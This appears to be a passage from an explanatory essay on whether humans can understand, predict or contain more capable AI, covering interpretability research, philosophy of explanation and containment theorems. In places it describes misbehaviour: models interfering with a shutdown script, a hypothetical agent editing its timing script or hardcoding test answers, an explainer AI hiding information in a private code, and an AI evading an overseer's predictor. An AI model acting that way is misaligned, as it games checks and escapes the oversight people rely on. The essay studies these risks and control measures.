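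In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". All the sentences Drori used to isolate the circuit had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using either the gender of the first name, which is the correct rule, or the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the procedure 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that passed. Many of these circuits contained only the second rule and got the same-gender sentences wrong.

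This is a small-scale version of the gap argument. The procedure searches a huge number of circuits for a small one that passes a test. Because the test has a gap, the search finds circuits that pass without matching the model. Drori's version set deleted parts to zero instead of their average. Drori thinks the original version might give more faithful circuits, but that they would need around 100 parts for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The results are evidence against the procedure for isolating circuits, not against training sparse models. They also don't undermine the bracket prediction, which the researchers confirmed on the full model.

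One commenter on Drori's post suggests a harder test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded parts to switch back on. Gao and colleagues likewise say that full confidence in their circuits would need some form of causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing replaces a model's activations with activations from other inputs that, according to the explanation, should make no difference. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

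Gao admits that every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure progress, and hopes that better tests could lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. But a test on which every method scores zero can't show which method is closest to succeeding. For now, researchers must rely on weaker tests, and Drori's circuits passed one of those despite being wrong.

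### Must someone hold all the detail?

The first commenter on Gao's post doubts that complete understanding is a coherent goal. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, it is out of reach, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. The commenter argues that looking up the relevant detail for one question at a time, as Gao might suggest, wouldn't solve this. Being certain of even one answer still depends on all the detail, because the person has to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model would change it. For example, suppose someone has found the neuron that makes the agent edit its timing script. Before concluding that the agent will never edit the script when that neuron is off, they have to rule out every other route to the same action.

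Gao could settle for answers that are very reliable but not certain. The commenter used to be more optimistic about getting such answers, but now thinks the way networks behave makes this hard in practice. When researchers delete one part, later parts sometimes compensate, so an important part can look unimportant. Some attention heads also reduce the model's support for the answer that the rest of the model favours. The commenter likes most of the research and wants it to continue, but asks why anyone would still call the project ambitious if it accepts uncertain answers.

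One reply is that nobody has to hold all the detail at once if people or software can check it piece by piece. Sparse models make this easier because they have fewer connections than ordinary models, in which each neuron has thousands. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. To rule out hidden influences on those components, someone has to examine the other 32, which is manageable. But the bracket circuit already has 283 connections to the rest of its network, plus 1,217 from parts that the researchers left out of their simplified account. The researchers think this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

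Local explanations also have to fit together. A mathematician in the same discussion asks whether researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of possible inputs but none that holds for all inputs. Local explanations could still support a safety claim if the regions covered every input that mattered, but someone would have to show that they did.

The commenter who worried about selecting models by a signal defends the research without claiming it will provide certainty. They think a method is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. This is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't answer the objection that certainty requires all the detail.

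### Letting AIs do the explaining

If the detail is too much for people, an AI might keep track of it for them. *Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, a December 2025 response to both Nanda and Gao, proposes training AI assistants on tasks that require knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting the effect of changing a neuron. The assistant would learn as much about the model as it could and answer people's questions. In one early version, the first half of the assistant compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, which people can also read, and the second half must answer using only that list.

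However, the assistant is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands. Olah raised this worry in 2023, comparing AI explanations to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which is too long for a person to follow. He accepted that interpretability might eventually need AI, but doubted whether people could trust one AI to audit another. He preferred that humans verify the important parts.

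People can check some of an AI explainer's work without trusting it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked a language model to describe when a single weight in a transformer matters by writing a short program that picks out places in a text. They removed the weight and measured how much worse the transformer predicted the text. Then they restored the weight only in the places the program picked out. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it in those places leaves the loss only 0.001 above its original value. The description then accounts for 90% of the effect. To pass, a description has to account for at least 75% of the effect, all the other places together can account for at most 25%, and the program can't pick out more than half of the text.

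The checks greatly reduced the share of weights that counted as explained. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary model, 12% of the sampled weights had a description that passed on the text given to the explainer, but only 0.4% had one that passed reliably on new text. The first figure was therefore 30 times too high. In OpenAI's sparse model, the share fell from 37% to 15%.

Another way to check an explanation of a model's activations is to rebuild the activations from it. If the explanation is good, a separate program should be able to do this from the explanation alone, and the model should work as well with the rebuilt activations as with the originals. But passing this test doesn't guarantee that the explanation means what people think it means. If the explainer and the rebuilding program are trained together, they could develop a private code in which the choice of words carries information that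 a human reader would miss.

Machine-checked proofs require even less trust in the explainer. An AI could write a proof that the two-input agent edits the script only when it is stuck and has permission, and a simple program could verify every step, so it wouldn't matter how the AI found the proof or whether it was trying to mislead anyone. Nobody can prove a claim like "this model never deceives people" this way, partly because nobody can state the claim precisely enough. The Alignment Research Center is looking for mathematical explanations that would be easier to find than proofs.

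None of these checks shows that the explainer has included everything important. Suppose it reports the agent's plan to speed up the main loop but omits the plan to edit the script if that fails. An intervention might confirm that the first plan is real, and a reconstruction might still score well if the second plan accounts for only a small part of the activations. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, adds that tools that turn activations into sentences can describe thoughts the model never had, and that readers can't trace a sentence back to the part of the activation that produced it.

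Developers could ask a second AI to check the first, but then they have to trust the second. An experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* shows how far developers can avoid relying on that trust. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, in smaller models. The agents had to describe each method before seeing its results, and a separate program scored the trained models, partly on a test that the operating system stopped the agents from accessing. For all ten problems, the model trained with the agents' top method did better than the untrained model on that hidden test. But the monitor that checked the agents' code for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could share their blind spots.

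Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing benchmarks could measure, and they warn that automated researchers may be more dangerous where flawed human judgement would let errors pass. One hard-to-supervise task they mention is getting a model to reveal what it knows. An AI asked to explain what another model was planning would face much the same task, and people could grade its answers with confidence only if they had planted the plan in that model themselves.

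## The case that all understanding contains black boxes

People fly in aircraft, take medicines and hire accountants without a complete explanation of any of them. Critics of the gap argument infer that a gap in an explanation isn't enough to make a system unsafe, and that explaining AI without black boxes would meet a standard no science has met. Philosophers worked out much of this case decades before large language models existed, by studying how biologists and physicists explain things.

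### Where explanations stop

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, describe a mechanism as a set of things and activities, organised so that they regularly bring about some change. An explanation shows how each stage produces the next. One of their examples is a nerve signal arriving at the end of a nerve cell. The change in voltage repels positive charges in a protein, the protein twists and opens a pore in the cell's membrane, and sodium ions flow in. If biologists couldn't say what opened the pore, the explanation would be incomplete.

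Even an explanation without gaps stops somewhere. A full account of what holds a protein together would involve quantum mechanics, but molecular biologists seldom go that far. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out". Researchers stop at the components their field treats as unproblematic, and this stopping point differs between fields and can change over time. By this standard, an interpretability researcher who explains a model's behaviour in terms of features, without explaining the features further, is doing what biologists do.

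The comparison is imperfect because biologists' black boxes mostly lie below the level of their explanations. In a neural network, the bottom level is plain arithmetic, and the black box lies between the arithmetic and the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that research on this middle level can succeed only if humans can understand the general methods that networks learn.

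Machamer and colleagues call an account with black boxes in the middle a "mechanism sketch". The biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew one in 1953 to show how cells make proteins. It included the source of energy and the place where proteins form, but no step that put amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. In 1954 James Watson proposed a step to fill this gap, in which differently shaped holes in RNA molecules each held a different amino acid. His proposal fitted the evidence at the time, but it was wrong. Biologists later found that the RNA where proteins form is very similar across species, so its holes could hardly explain why different species have different proteins.

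Words can also hide gaps in understanding. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver warns about "filler terms" such as "activate", "encode" and "represent", which often stand for a process that nobody can describe. They are harmless if everyone remembers that they are placeholders, or if someone can replace them with a known process. Interpretability researchers often use these words. A researcher who reports that a feature "represents deception" may know which texts activate it but not what the rest of the model does with it.

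Craver also thinks a complete description of most mechanisms would be useless to people because it would contain too many factors to keep track of, so good explanations leave things out on purpose. But he doesn't think predicting something well is enough to explain it. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predict the electrical behaviour of many kinds of nerve cell, and they insisted they hadn't explained that behaviour. An explanation would also show when the pattern in the behaviour breaks down.

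Craver illustrates the difference with experiments in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to avoid the trap, apparently by always inserting the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. When the experimenter turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept following this rule. The rule predicted success, but the chimpanzees didn't know why it worked and couldn't tell when it was no longer needed.

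### Which details make no difference

Leaving out a detail is safe if it doesn't affect what people want to predict. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes "nearly decomposable" systems, in which most details have this property. In these systems, the parts within each subsystem affect one another strongly, and the subsystems affect one another weakly.

His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees, and the room next to it has two at 2 and 10 degrees. After a few hours the first room will be at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 6. After several days both will be at 13. An observer needs only one thermometer in each room to predict the slow change between them. If the first room's cubicles had started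 at 19 and 21 degrees, the second room would have warmed up in almost exactly the same way.

Anyone studying this building can treat each room as a black box with an average temperature. Simon thought many natural and social systems have a similar structure, and that this is a major reason people can understand them despite their limited memories. He added that people might be largely unable to understand complex systems without this structure. If so, the systems people have understood so far are a biased sample, and success with them is weak evidence that people will understand neural networks.

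*Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on the paper, raises the problem of non-linear systems, in which a small difference can have a large effect. Suppose one cubicle has a sprinkler that goes off at 29 degrees. Then it matters a great deal whether the cubicles started at 10 and 30 degrees or at 19 and 21, although the average is the same.

The two-input agent described earlier has a threshold of this kind. Suppose it is stuck in half of its jobs and has permission to edit the timing script in half of them. If it never has permission when it is stuck, it never edits the script. If it always has permission when it is stuck, it edits the script in half of its jobs. The averages are the same in both cases, so someone who knew only the averages couldn't tell how often it edits the script.

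Large models contain huge numbers of thresholds, and all the layers of a transformer read from and add to one running total, called the residual stream. Such a model may not divide into parts that can be understood separately. OpenAI has trained models with few connections, partly to encourage this kind of division.

### Relying on what other people know

Some knowledge is too large for one person to hold. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes a particle physics article with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about another 50. The physicists then examined more than two million pictures to find 47 of the events they were studying. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article.

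Hardwig concludes that people can rationally believe something because someone else has good evidence for it, even if they couldn't understand the evidence themselves. Otherwise most of modern science wouldn't count as knowledge. But he also says that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, someone had measured or calculated each number. If a user asks why a large model took a shortcut, the chain ends with a developer who doesn't know either, even though they can read every weight.

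The philosopher Paul Humphreys studied a similar situation in computer simulations, which can have far more steps than anyone could follow. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt his idea that a system is opaque to people who don't know the parts that matter for their purposes. By this definition, a model could be transparent enough to recommend music but too opaque to screen airport luggage.

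People are poor judges of how much they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
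4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and then rated their understanding again.

Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. Later researchers found the same illusion in children and experts. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it.

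Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) have since argued, in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, that scientists suffer from similar illusions, and that scientific understanding is rarely complete and may never be. They describe how Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three outcomes with dice was most likely, but gave an explanation that would have produced wrong answers for slightly different problems. They also note that aircraft manufacturers have equations for airflow over a wing but still test their designs in wind tunnels. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, agrees that explanations are always incomplete and recommends treating each one as provisional and trying to refute it.

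These findings support both sides. They confirm that people get by with much less understanding than they think they have. They also suggest that people often don't know where their own black boxes are, which makes it hard to be careful around them.

### Seven decades of aspirin

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. In the 72 years between, doctors knew that the drug reduced pain and fever and could make the stomach bleed, but they didn't know why.

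They could use the drug fairly safely because past patients were a good guide to how it would affect future ones. Every tablet contained the same chemical, and people took it in limited doses. Enormous numbers of people took it, and most harms appeared quickly, in the person who had taken it.

Vane's discovery was still useful. Prostaglandins help protect the lining of the stomach, so the discovery explained why the same drug relieved pain and caused bleeding. Aspirin also blocks a related substance that makes blood clot, which gave doctors a reason to test low doses against heart attacks. Craver expects explanations to have these benefits because they tell people what will happen under conditions they haven't tried. Vane's explanation also stops at a certain level of detail. A chemist can describe how aspirin attaches to the enzyme that makes prostaglandins, and a physicist can describe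 the bond, but a doctor needs neither description.

However, decades of use and a partial explanation of how aspirin works had not revealed one of its dangers. In the early 1980s, studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness that damages the brain and liver, mostly in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. When the United States began requiring a warning on the label in 1986, aspirin had been on sale for more than 80 years, and researchers had known its main mechanism for 15.

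### Three separate claims

People who defend black boxes often make three claims at once:

- No human understanding is free of black boxes.
- A black box is harmless if people know the limits of what it can do to the things around it.
- People trust one another without reading each other's brains, so they could trust an AI in the same way.

All understanding almost certainly contains black boxes, but this can't refute the gap argument, which starts from much the same idea. It does make it unreasonable to demand an explanation with no black boxes at all. Yudkowsky and Soares take the understanding of Deep Blue's engineers as their standard, and those engineers didn't need to explain the physics of its chips, so even this strict standard allows black boxes below the level of the explanation.

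Most of the practical case depends on the claim about limits, and a fuse shows how that claim can be true. Someone can plug an unfamiliar appliance into a socket with a 13-amp fuse without knowing what is inside the appliance, because the fuse will blow if it draws far too much current. The fuse sets this limit, so the limit holds even if the appliance is faulty. By contrast, people knew aspirin's limits only from experience, and they were wrong about them for children with flu.

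Kästner and Crook give an example from AI in which past experience failed to predict a model's behaviour. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label on it with the word "phone". Ordinary reliability tests had given no reason to expect this. Researchers looked inside the model and found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in new cases. Kästner and Crook conclude that safety in high-stakes settings requires knowing how the whole system is organised, because nobody can test every input.

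The claim about trusting people leaves out most of the reasons that trust works. People know roughly what other people want and fear because they have similar brains and similar lives. They also have a long record of how humans behave when tempted, and they can punish cheaters. A language model trained on human writing can produce the words of a trustworthy person without any of the causes that make those words good evidence of trustworthiness in a human.

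### A terabyte with no short explanation

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a co-author argue against the mechanistic approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare AI models to the weather and the brain. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the air, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up what every neuron contributed. People can't always explain their own decisions either, such as why they chose one parking space over the one beside it.

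Hendrycks and his co-author also argue that an advanced model is probably too large for a short explanation to capture. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, under a billionth of the size. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A summary could describe the main patterns, but it would omit the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

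The argument about size is weaker than it looks because, as Simon pointed out, a description can be shorter than the thing it describes. He took a square of 64 letters, built from a few repeated blocks, and described it exactly with 35 symbols. A square with no repetition would have been its own shortest description. Whether a model has a short description therefore depends largely on how much repetition it contains, which researchers can investigate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect to find some, since models learn from a world full of regularities. They also note that a short description may explain nothing, as with a zip file. But an overseer who only wants to know whether a plan involves deception doesn't need a short explanation of the whole model.

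Hendrycks and his co-author also point to the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different ones on another dataset. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts became less effective when the format of the questions changed slightly. In May 2025, before OpenAI's work on sparse models, AI Frontiers called the field's returns "roughly nonexistent".

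They recommend starting instead from high-level representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. In representation engineering, researchers might compare a model's activations when it is honest and when it is lying, find the direction in which they differ, and strengthen or weaken the activations in that direction. Hendrycks and his co-author report that such methods have made models more honest and harder to attack. As evidence that the individual parts matter less than their organisation, they note that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers.

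But a pattern that summarises thousands of neurons can also lose rare cases. An "honesty" direction that works on ordinary questions might not detect an unusual kind of deception. Starting from the top reduces how much people have to explain, but it doesn't show that the rest is harmless.

The 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* supports the case against working upwards from the parts. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at spotting dangerous objects, so a list of features wouldn't show which kind of model it was. Another example in the essay is a problem for both approaches. If a model follows the instructions in a recipe book, its behaviour depends on what the book says, which nobody can find out by looking only at the model.

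### One safeguard among several

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he no longer expected any method to provide the confidence this would have given, and recommended a portfolio of safeguards. Earlier that year, he had argued that neither interpretability nor tests of outward behaviour was on course to be highly reliable against superintelligence, though he allowed that large numbers of AI researchers might change that. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He thought people who rejected behavioural tests for falling short of this standard often failed to apply it to interpretability.

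Safety engineers describe layered safeguards with the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer has holes but the holes are in different places. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which misses one deceptive plan in ten. If their failures are independent, one plan in a thousand gets past all three. If all three miss the same plans, one in ten gets past, and the extra layers add nothing. So even a mediocre method for inspecting activations can be valuable if it fails on different cases from the other safeguards.

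Google DeepMind had already begun to change direction in March 2025, when its researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority after a simple baseline outperformed them at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The team later adopted the "pragmatic" approach described earlier, and Nanda's rule is to try the simplest method first.

An investigation Nanda described to Wiblin shows how this works. Some models had interfered with a script that was going to shut them down while they were solving maths problems, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. A member of Nanda's team read the models' written reasoning and found that they seemed confused about their instructions, because they had been told to finish the problems and a shutdown would prevent that. The team tested this explanation by telling the models that allowing the shutdown mattered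 more than finishing, and the resistance fell to zero. It also disappeared when the team told a model that they would delete and replace it after the task and asked it to let this happen.

The team solved this problem without looking at any activations. The result is good evidence about those models in that situation, because changing the suspected cause removed the behaviour. But it relied on the models writing down reasoning that pointed to the cause, which models don't always do. In other work that Nanda took part in, models gave inconsistent answers about which of two elements had the larger atomic number when researchers swapped the elements' order in the question. The written reasoning supported each answer and never mentioned the order.

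People who check only a model's behaviour can misjudge what an edit changed inside it, as Nanda's account of an older experiment shows. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to the tower by way of Rome. They seemed to have replaced one fact with another. Later work found that a model edited this way could also say Barack Obama was born in Rome if the question first mentioned the Eiffel Tower. The edit had apparently added a new association strong enough to override the old one. Nanda thinks many attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge suppress it in the same way. Someone with full control of the model can then recover the knowledge quite easily, so the difference between deleting and suppressing it matters even when both produce the same test answers.

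### Materials and opponents

Engineers built with steel for decades before physicists explained how its crystals deform. A proponent of the gap argument can accept this and reply that a capable AI with aims of its own could look for whatever its overseers had missed. A crack in steel may form at a point the engineer overlooked, but not because of the oversight. Likewise, doctors' ignorance of aspirin's effect on children made the drug more dangerous only because nobody took precautions.

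Other people can search for our mistakes too, but they are roughly our equals. Hardwig writes that bias or bad faith matters less among peers, who can test each other's arguments, because "they will be found out". A layperson who suspects an expert can usually do little more than ask other experts. If an AI were more capable than every human in some field, everyone would be in the layperson's position, and the only experts to ask would be other AIs.

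This is a good reply to the examples of steel and aspirin, but people also have long experience of controlling opponents they can't fully understand. Banks, for instance, usually separate the staff who make trades from the staff who record them, so a dishonest trader needs an accomplice. The rule works without anyone knowing what the trader is thinking. Barings Bank let Nick Leeson do both jobs in Singapore, and he concealed losses that had grown to more than £800 million by the time the bank collapsed in 1995.

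Markets use similar limits. A clearing house, which guarantees trades between firms, makes each firm deposit money to cover possible losses. If a firm has deposited £10 million and loses £8 million, the deposit protects the others. The clearing house doesn't need to understand the firm's strategy, but it does need to estimate how large the loss could be, because the deposit wouldn't cover a loss of £15 million.

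Security engineers go further and assume that an intelligent attacker is looking for the weakest point. One of Simon's examples shows both the strength of this approach and how it can fail. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar guessing at random needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. At one attempt per second, this would take more than a trillion years, however clever the burglar is. But if each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can solve them one at a time in about 500 attempts, or a little over eight minutes. The calculation for the silent safe is correct, but it assumes that the burglar learns nothing until the door opens.

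The same methods would help with the agent that edits its timing script. The company could store the script on a separate machine that the agent can't change. This would prevent the edit whatever the agent was planning, without anyone having to find the neuron responsible. But the agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, which would raise the score without making the program any faster on real work. The company could respond by keeping the test inputs secret, and would then have to consider what else the agent's code might do in use.

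Law, markets and security engineering therefore show that people can use a black box that is working against them, as long as the limits on it don't depend on its cooperation. These limits don't reveal its plans. They work best when it has few ways to affect the world and people can check what it produces. An agent that may only return a number between 1 and 10 is easy to contain but isn't very useful. One that designs drugs or runs a company's computers has to affect the world in ways that nobody can list in advance, and its overseers may be unable to judge its work.

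These institutions also rely on someone strong enough to enforce the rules and to recover when the rules fail. When Barings went bankrupt, the rest of the banking system survived and Leeson went to prison. Limits on AI systems would need the same backing.

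## Whether a less capable mind can predict a more capable one

Several writers argue that people could never predict the plans of an AI more capable than themselves. Their arguments, which range from a remark about chess to a theorem from May 2026, are strongest against forecasts of exact actions and against complete explanations. They are much weaker against forecasts of a single property of a plan, such as whether it involves deception.

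### Surer of the result than of the moves

When the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about a mind much greater than a human one, an editor rejected the story, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, generalizes the point. In domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones, because if they could, they could make the same moves and play just as well.

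Tic-tac-toe is simple enough for perfect play. Players can fill its nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders (9 × 8 × 7 × ... × 1). Anyone can learn never to lose, and then even the most capable opponent can only draw. Chess is a rich domain, meaning it has far too many possibilities for anyone to search. With about 30 legal moves per turn, a game of 40 moves by each side could go in roughly 10^118 ways. A better player can therefore keep finding good moves that a weaker one has missed.

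Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when an observer can't hold all its possible strategies in mind. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice knows that it won't knock the board over. That confidence depends on what the machine can affect. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe machine that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent relies on facts the observer doesn't know, as in the earlier air conditioner example. An AI that is less competent than people overall can also surprise them if it searches among options that humans find hard to explore.

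Vingean uncertainty is the state of being surer of the result than of the actions that will bring it about. Chess ratings put numbers on it. The Elo system converts the difference *d* between two players' ratings into the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a player rated 800 points higher has an expected score of 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

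The formula doesn't predict individual moves. Suppose a spectator can narrow each of the stronger player's 40 moves to three equally likely candidates. The chance of guessing the whole sequence is 1 in 3^40, or about 1 in 12 billion billion, but the spectator can still be almost certain who will win.

This confidence can't come from the spectator's forecasts of individual moves. A second player could pick each move at random, with the same probabilities that the spectator assigns to the strong player's possible moves. The spectator's forecast of the next move would be the same for both players, but the random player would lose far more often. A surprising move by the random player is probably a blunder, while one by the strong player suggests that it has seen something the spectator missed.

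### The forecast depends on the goal

An Elo forecast assumes that both players want to win. If the 800-point favourite has taken a bribe to lose, it will almost certainly lose, and it will probably be good at making the loss look natural. A spectator who thinks there is a 50% chance of a bribe should expect the favourite to score about 0.5 (half of 0.99 plus half of 0), the same as if the players were equal. The expected score would still be about 0.5 if the favourite were even stronger.

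Deep Blue's engineers knew its goal because they had built the program to win at chess. With a powerful AI that comes out of training, the goal is what people are unsure about. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that people therefore can't assume a known goal and treat the prediction problem as solved. They consider what an AI's "goal" might be:

- It might be a summary of the AI's behaviour, in the sense that rabbits desire carrots because they tend to eat them. People would then have to know what the AI tends to do before they could know its goal.
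- It might be something the AI learned in training. Suppose engineers train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. It may have learned to prefer red ground, and might start painting everything red once it has access to paint.
- It might be something that engineers build in directly. This would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it "a technological fantasy" for the kind of AI that companies train today.

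They think that finding out what the robot has learned already requires predicting what it will do. But researchers could also look inside it. If they found a circuit that favoured any action likely to put more red on the ground, and confirmed its effect with interventions, they would have evidence about the robot's goal before anyone gave it paint. Mechanistic understanding could therefore tell them enough about the robot's goal to forecast the outcome, even if nobody could foresee its exact movements.

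### A proof about unaided thought

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of an AI smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
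4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The third step fails if the person has help. Someone who cheats at chess with a phone makes the same moves as the program on it, but doesn't have its skill. Arbital's more careful version of the principle covers only prediction without "machine aid". One reader there objects that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper. They could in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. At one position per second without rest, a person would need more than six years to reproduce a second of its work, and over 1,100 years for a three-minute move. So the proof is about what people can work out for themselves in a reasonable time.

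Running a copy of the AI avoids this limit, but each run predicts the action for only one input and doesn't explain it. The two-input agent described earlier keeps optimising on three of its four possible inputs and edits the timing script on the fourth. Someone who ran a copy on only the first three would have no warning of the edit. The copy also needs to be isolated from the outside world, or it could do the harm that the test was meant to predict.

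Even for unaided thought, the proof is compatible with very accurate forecasts. It shows only that a person less capable than the superintelligence must miss some of its decisions. That person could foresee 999 of every 1,000 moves and still lose every game if the missed moves were the decisive ones. This is little comfort to overseers, since the missed decisions could also be the dangerous ones.

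The proof also doesn't apply to forecasts of a single property. Correctly predicting that a chess program will castle within ten moves doesn't teach someone to play like it. Likewise, discovering that an AI intends to hide a change from its user doesn't give someone the AI's abilities, so there is no contradiction.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can make statistical forecasts that beat random guessing. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied processes whose exact course nobody can calculate without going through every step, and found that some are still predictable in outline. He also quotes several writers who think parts of the future after superintelligence are predictable. Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. Nick Bostrom suggests looking at the values of the people who will create the superintelligence, though this works only if the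 AI ends up with the values they intended. Yudkowsky and a co-author suggest that people might predict the consequences of running a smarter agent "by inspecting its design".

Yampolskiy still concludes that unpredictability means completely safe AI will never be possible. His proof doesn't establish this, because people could know that every plan an AI might form is safe in some respect without knowing which plan it will choose.

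### When the AI can run the predictor too

Another argument by Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would rule out even predicting whether a particular AI will behave safely. They assume that no intelligent agent can know the result of its own deliberation for certain before it deliberates. If a simple procedure could predict whether the AI would act harmfully, the AI could run the procedure on itself and learn the result before deliberating. They conclude that no such procedure can exist.

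However, they admit that an outsider who knew enough about a person's brain might predict whether that person would choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. The person couldn't use this method to save time, because it would take far more computation than deciding. But the argument applies only to procedures simpler than the AI, and overseers could use one that is slower than the AI's own deliberation. The argument also concerns certainty, and someone who hasn't chosen between pasta and ratatouille can already be extremely confident that they won't poison the other guests.

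*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that a predictor that works for every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be very complex. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, one can build a sequence by always writing the opposite of the program's prediction. The program will be wrong every time, although the recipe for the sequence is hardly longer than the program itself.

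The same paper shows that a simple predictor can succeed on some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, if a sequence is a million random bits followed by endless zeros, a program that always predicts 0 will be wrong on about half of the random bits and right on every bit after them.

A simpler mind can therefore predict some of a more complex mind's behaviour, but not necessarily all of it. The sequence that defeats its predictor also shows how an adversarial AI could evade prediction. If the AI could run its overseers' forecasting tool, it could look at the forecast and do something else. Keeping the tool away from the AI would prevent this direct method, though the AI might still guess roughly how the tool works.

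### All programs and one program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any that some programs have and others lack.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this to harm. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people. For any program T that is isolated from the world and can't do harm itself, someone could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops, so checking it for harm would show whether T stops. Turing proved that it is impossible to determine this for every T, so the checker can't exist.

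Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They conclude that nobody can compute a perfect containment strategy, and that overseers will always have to accept some chance of error, however small.

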